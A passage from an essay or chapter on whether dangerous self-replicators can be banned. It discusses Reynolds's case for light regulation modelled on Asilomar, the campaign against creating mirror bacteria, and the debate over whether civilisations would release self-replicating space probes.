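- **Concealment.** Researchers need only computers and microscopes that they can build themselves.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any work near the boundary, which would slow honest researchers and miss the secret ones.
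- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of research could leave a few hostile states with a monopoly.

The last reason uses the same arithmetic as Bostrom's, but Reynolds draws the opposite conclusion. Bostrom asks what it would take to make prevention nearly perfect, while Reynolds assumes nobody can do that and wants the responsible countries to stay ahead. How well Reynolds's approach works depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, which the calculations on guards showed to be doubtful for fast replicators.

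Reynolds's model is the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments, and most of their colleagues observed it. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to draft safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health adopted the next year for the research it funded. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily. Reynolds thinks professional habits of this kind catch misconduct that officials would never notice. He also warns that very strict laws can backfire because officials are reluctant to apply them. By 1990, for instance, the US workplace safety agency had regulated only ten of the many toxic substances found in workplaces.

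Reynolds's model worked for honest scientists, but it did not have to prevent a catastrophe, because the early fears turned out to be exaggerated. It also did not restrain states. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building its secret programme. Reynolds says that the real problem with nanotechnology is abuse, and that licences and built-in limits would not stop a determined offender. Light rules could therefore support a cap on ordinary machines, where some cheating is tolerable, but they are poorly suited to free-living replicators, because one offender might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

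### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to forbid one replicator, the mirror bacterium, before anyone makes it. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things use only one. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

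In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to this one. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not infect or digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows that they are safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

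The campaign became more organised in 2025. Scientists, funders and officials met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Much of the argument was about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make such drugs much cheaper, but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that the international community still had no plan for the risk. The prohibition had no inspectors or penalties and depended on scientists and funders to restrain themselves.

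Even so, this is a good test of relinquishment, because conditions are about as favourable as they could be. Few laboratories have the skills, the work would take years, and most of the benefits come from molecules the ban would still allow. Researchers can study possible defences without making the organism. A ban on nanobots or armed drones would require its supporters to give up far more. The conditions for a mirror-life ban will worsen as the tools improve, so a register of laboratories able to make large mirror molecules would be easier to set up now than in ten years.

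### Would anyone release self-replicating probes?

No authority could enforce a cap across the whole Galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any advanced civilisation would explore space with self-replicating probes. Each would travel to another star, build copies of itself from asteroids and send them on. Ellery estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the Galaxy in about a million years, a short time compared with its age. Since we see no probes, Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

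Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such machines. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), they feared that a mutation could lead the probes to destroy their makers' home or escape every limit on their numbers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives their figure of about 10^47 probes after 150 generations, which would then cannibalise one another. The Galaxy's stars and gas have a total mass of roughly 10^41 kilograms, so that many probes could average no more than about a milligram each. The figure is best read as showing that unchecked growth would exhaust the Galaxy's material.

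Others had already raised the objection. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) summarises letters to *Physics Today* in which some readers asked whether an intelligent civilisation would be stupid enough to build the probes. Radiation in space might alter their programs, and they might come to treat their makers as competitors. One reader remarked that man, a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a taste for exploration, had already overrun the Earth.

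Tipler had conceded the danger of mutation in the paper that Sagan and Newman were answering, but thought designers could build in restrictions. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) repeats his point that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum could make any mutated probe fail before it was finished. He also estimates that, even without special engineering, the risk of a "cancerous" probe in the whole Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, because filling the Galaxy takes far fewer replications than a human life involves.

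That estimate is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that a probe miscopies itself about as rarely as a human cell. This is untested, since nobody has built such a probe. A runaway probe could also keep spreading, unlike a tumour, which dies with its patient. Predators might not catch it because, as the 2013 paper points out, probes always travel outwards at top speed, and a predator with the same top speed would struggle to overtake them.

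Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if every civilisation shows restraint for as long as it lasts. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) presents the opposing case, that a single civilisation that decided to send probes would have reached every star by now. Ellery doubts that fear of the dangers would stop anyone from developing such useful machines. He sees many reasons to send probes, such as insurance against disaster at home, and only one reason not to, a lack of interest in gaining information. Every civilisation would have to share that lack of interest. Reynolds made the same objection to a ban on Earth, that it must be universal and perfect to work.

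We would see an empty sky whether every other civilisation had kept its replicators at zero or no other civilisation had ever existed. An empty sky might even be consistent with a few well-controlled probes in the Galaxy, since nobody has searched the asteroids closely enough to rule them out.
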